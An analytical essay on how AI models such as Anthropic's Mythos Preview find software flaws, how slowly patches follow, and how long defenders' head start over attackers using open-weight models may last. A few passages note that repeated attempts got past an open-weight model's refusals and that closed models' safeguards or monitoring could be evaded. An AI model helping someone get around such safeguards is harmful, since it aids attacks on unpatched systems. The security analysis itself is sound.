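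Because reports keep arriving, the overall share of flaws patched makes maintainers look slower than they are. A fairer measure is the share of the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 that had a patch by November 2, when all of them were at least 164 days old. Anthropic doesn't publish this figure, but it cannot be more than 39 percent, or 629 flaws. If Anthropic later withdrew 245 of these reports, the highest number an outside count found in late summer, the limit rises to 47 percent. Either way, more than half of the early reports had no known patch after five months.

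In May, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws but only about 2 percent of the rest, so they seem to have fixed the dangerous ones first. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. By November it had sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of those are probably mistakes.

Many more possible flaws had not reached maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws found. In November the share was 1.7 percent.

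Outsiders had reason to doubt the early claims. In April, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, searched public records and found 75 that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. After the May update, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

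Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records for VulnCheck when the Glasswing project was almost five months old. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Of the five findings sent to the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a real vulnerability.

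Garrity still thinks that AI is very useful for finding flaws, and the November figures support him. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed. But Anthropic hired those firms, and the confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The number of patches is the safer measure, as Anthropic itself says, because a maintainer had to agree that there was something to fix.

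Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims about flaws that it must keep secret until a patch exists, much as British officials in the 1930s could not check the Air Staff's warnings about bombers. Anthropic therefore publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in advance, so that anyone can confirm that the details match when they come out. A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious.

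Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, others had independently found 9 percent of those within five months. The rate for RAND's older collection of zero-days was 5.7 percent in a year. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but one would expect a higher rate if many people are searching the same programs with similar tools. Some of those people may be attackers, who could find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

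### How fast attackers and owners moved in 2025

The two best-known annual reports on break-ins came out in the spring of 2026, but their data predate Mythos Preview and so describe conditions just before the window opened. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers attacks that the Google-owned company investigated in 2025. Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

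Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers used a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch was out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can mislead because a few long-lived zero-days can drag it down. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, although owners had 10 days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The mean also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and they never exploit most flaws. Even so, a fall of 70 days in seven years is large, and it happened before any model could reliably write exploits.

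Verizon's report measured how quickly and how often organizations fully patched flaws in the catalog that the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps of vulnerabilities attackers are known to be using. CyberScoop quotes the report's finding that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws, down from 38 percent.

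The 43-day median probably covers only the repairs that organizations completed, and so understates how long repair takes. A median over all of these flaws could not be that short if organizations never finished fixing three quarters of them. The figure is also close to the pace of 2001, when half of the machines infected by Code Red had the patch six to eight weeks after its release.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only nine days. His company, Qualys, supplied the patching data to Verizon and sells software for managing vulnerabilities. His median and the 43-day figure seem to measure different things. His counts each copy of a flaw separately, so a company that repairs 900 of its 1,000 machines in the first week brings the median down, while the 43-day figure measures the time until the last machine is repaired. In his data, 35 percent of the copies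 were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 percent in 2024, and about 9 percent had no prospect of repair.

Qualys counted 527 million copies of known-exploited flaws in 2025, up from 296 million the year before and 69 million four years earlier. Owners closed more of them than ever, but the number still open after 28 days rose from roughly 80 million in 2024 to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair, which is the kind of product his employer sells. Still, the figures show that volume was already the problem before AI models added thousands of new flaws.

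Some press coverage attributed more to AI than Verizon's researchers did. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes 31 percent of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks, but that figure covers every breach that began with a software flaw. Such breaches overtook those that began with stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers blame this more on owners falling behind with patches than on AI. Verizon nevertheless warned in its announcement, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, that AI was shortening the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours."

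Anthropic's later tests support the same conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours, where people had needed weeks. The researchers chose flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have been trained on descriptions of them.

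A simple calculation suggests how much the earlier arrival of exploits matters for a single flaw. Suppose that every 43 days, half of the owners who have not yet installed the patch do so, and that attackers used to need three weeks after its release to write an exploit. By then, 29 percent of machines would be patched, and the average exposure across all machines would be about 44 days. If the exploit arrives on the same day as the patch, average exposure rises to 62 days, 40 percent more. If owners also patched twice as fast, it would fall to 31 days, less than the original 44.

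The larger effect is probably that attackers will use more flaws. They ignored most published flaws when writing an exploit took an expert several weeks, but many of those flaws become worth trying if a model can write one in a few hours.

### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic promises to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, which allows 90 days for the maintainer to write a patch and 45 days for users to install it. Adding Verizon's median installation time of 43 days brings the total to 178 days, or just under six months.

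The head start ends when attackers can get a model as capable as the defenders'. The most likely route is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on private computers. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. Taking over one of the networks required 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

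On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and did much worse on the network. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the same margin, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August 7 and November 7, 2026. The table shows, under three assumptions, when half of the owners who finish patching would be protected from a flaw reported on April 7.

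| When the patch comes out | Days until half have installed it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| After two weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws | 57 | June 3 |
| At the 90-day deadline | 133 | August 18 |
| At the end of the full 135 days | 178 | October 2 |

By this estimate, six months is about as long as the head start, and the outcome depends on how quickly the patch is ready. The figure of 178 days is pessimistic for a flaw that is patched by the deadline, because the 45 days start as soon as the maintainer writes the patch, which may be early. Adding another 43 days to the 45 for installation also counts some of the same time twice.

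Most of what the 178-day sum leaves out makes the defenders' position worse. The 178 days start when Anthropic reports a flaw, but by November it had reported only about 13 percent of its candidates. A flaw reported on October 31, 2026, would reach day 178 on April 27, 2027. More than half of the early reports still had no known patch after 135 days, so their 43 days had not begun.

The gap AISI measured may also be the wrong one, because it compares open-weight models with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came before the jump to Mythos Preview. AISI says the result is "not predictive" of when open-weight models will make the same jump, which might take them longer because it was unusually large. The tests also probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because nobody tuned the setup for them. The simulated networks had no defenders.

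Criminals could also end defenders' head start before an open-weight model is released, by getting past a closed model's safeguards or stealing the model. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in AISI's tests comparable to Mythos Preview's, so Anthropic was not the only company whose models could give attackers a temporary advantage. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

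Finally, the calculation treats installing a patch as the end of the danger, but publishing the patch makes the flaw easier to exploit on systems that haven't been updated. Attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves because they can work it out from the patch, and a model can write the exploit in hours, while owners take weeks to update. A head start therefore protects people well against attacks on unknown flaws, but much less well against attacks based on the patches it produces.

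### Attacks, losses and forecasts

Three cases from the autumn of 2026 bear on whether attackers had caught up. In September, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning and attacks, reported a campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. In October, new flaws drew attention in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In November, Google reported finding a system of AI agents that builds exploits.

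These cases are different kinds of evidence. A campaign shows that someone was attacking real targets, though attackers had broken into old software for decades without AI. A flaw in a common language puts many sites at risk but does no damage until someone uses it. An exploit-building system is the best evidence of the three that the attack had become practical for others, because it shows that the method exists outside the laboratories' own tests. Measuring the harm would require a count of victims or stolen money, and there is no reliable total for flaws that AI found.

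The fourth date, when harm falls, cannot be set because nobody has established how far harm rose. Mandiant and Verizon will not publish their annual figures for 2026 until 2027, so a rise in ordinary break-ins could easily go unnoticed for months.

The number of published flaws is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Epoch AI, a research organization, found a sharp rise in vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. It thinks AI is almost certainly part of the reason but may not be the only one. A published flaw usually has a patch, so a rise may mean that defenders are reducing the number of flaws left to find. But a rise also gives attackers more flaws to use against owners who don't install patches.

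Some defenders are already struggling with AI-generated bug reports. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), argues that people can check only so many reports, however many AI produces. It says the backlog led to the closure of curl's reward program for people who report flaws and the Internet Bug Bounty on HackerOne. Many of the reports were worthless, according to Anthropic, so maintainers lost time to AI before any attacker used it against them.

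In May 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks forecast a window of three to five months for defenders, which would have closed between August and October. The PaperCut campaign and the PHP flaws fall inside or close to that period, and Google's finding came shortly after it. But the forecast is hard to test, because attacks on widely used programs happen almost every month. It would need to specify how many attacks, or how much money lost, would mark the end of the window. The forecast agrees fairly well with AISI's four to seven months, which would end between August and November, although AISI was careful not to apply its figure to Mythos Preview.

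Palo Alto Networks benefits when customers believe that time is short, and its *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* promotes the company's own incident responders alongside its warnings. Consultants' estimates of worm damage deserved suspicion for the same reason. Anthropic also has an interest because, as Schneier pointed out, a model that seems too dangerous to release is good publicity. AISI doesn't sell security products, so its agreement that the April models were a large jump counts for more.

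No forecast about AI has yet failed as badly as the British prediction of 600,000 dead in sixty days, because none gives a total that large or that exact. Carlini and colleagues expected only a "tumultuous" transition, which almost any outcome except calm would fit. The absence of a large worm by November is only mild evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because defenders had their head start for most of that time and because a criminal with a good exploit can earn more by staying quiet, as botnet operators learned after 2004.

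### Old remedies in new use

Automatic updates protected home computers after 2004, and Carlini and colleagues recommend turning them on wherever possible. They can work well, as with Firefox, where Mozilla finds a flaw, fixes it and sends out a new version that most users receive without doing anything. Anthropic also urges software makers to release security fixes sooner instead of holding them for scheduled releases, and to keep prompting users who run old versions.

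Software makers are releasing more patches. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects its monthly patch count to keep growing for some time. More patches can mean a longer queue for organizations that test each one before installing it. The slowdown in Verizon's figures came before this increase.

Safe defaults have made less progress. Anthropic advises administrators to tighten the default settings of their networks, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs. These measures help even when a patch comes too late. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, has argued that telling people to patch faster is no longer enough and that they should expose fewer systems to the internet. So far this is mostly advice that administrators can ignore, whereas Microsoft protected Windows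 users without any action on their part when it turned on the firewall by default.

AI companies' control over their own models is the nearest thing to a central spam filter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block them and ban the customer. It can improve these checks for everyone at once, as Gmail could. Anthropic has a program that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the restrictions, so that its checks stop fewer legitimate users.

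An open-weight model has no such filter, and its developers cannot recall it or monitor its users. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. One long run on a simulated network cost about $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far for the money, but someone attacking thousands of organizations can tolerate a lower success rate, as spammers did.

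Large companies are also using AI to repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the tool with the model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers were patching flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two groups of flaws differed in kind and in how much they had been checked. Anthropic plausibly attributes much of the gap in speed to the companies changing their own software, while open-source projects rely on volunteers and a slower process of private reports.

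Those volunteers have received modest help by comparison. Anthropic has joined with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and check reports. By November 2, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, nearly six times as many as they had patched.
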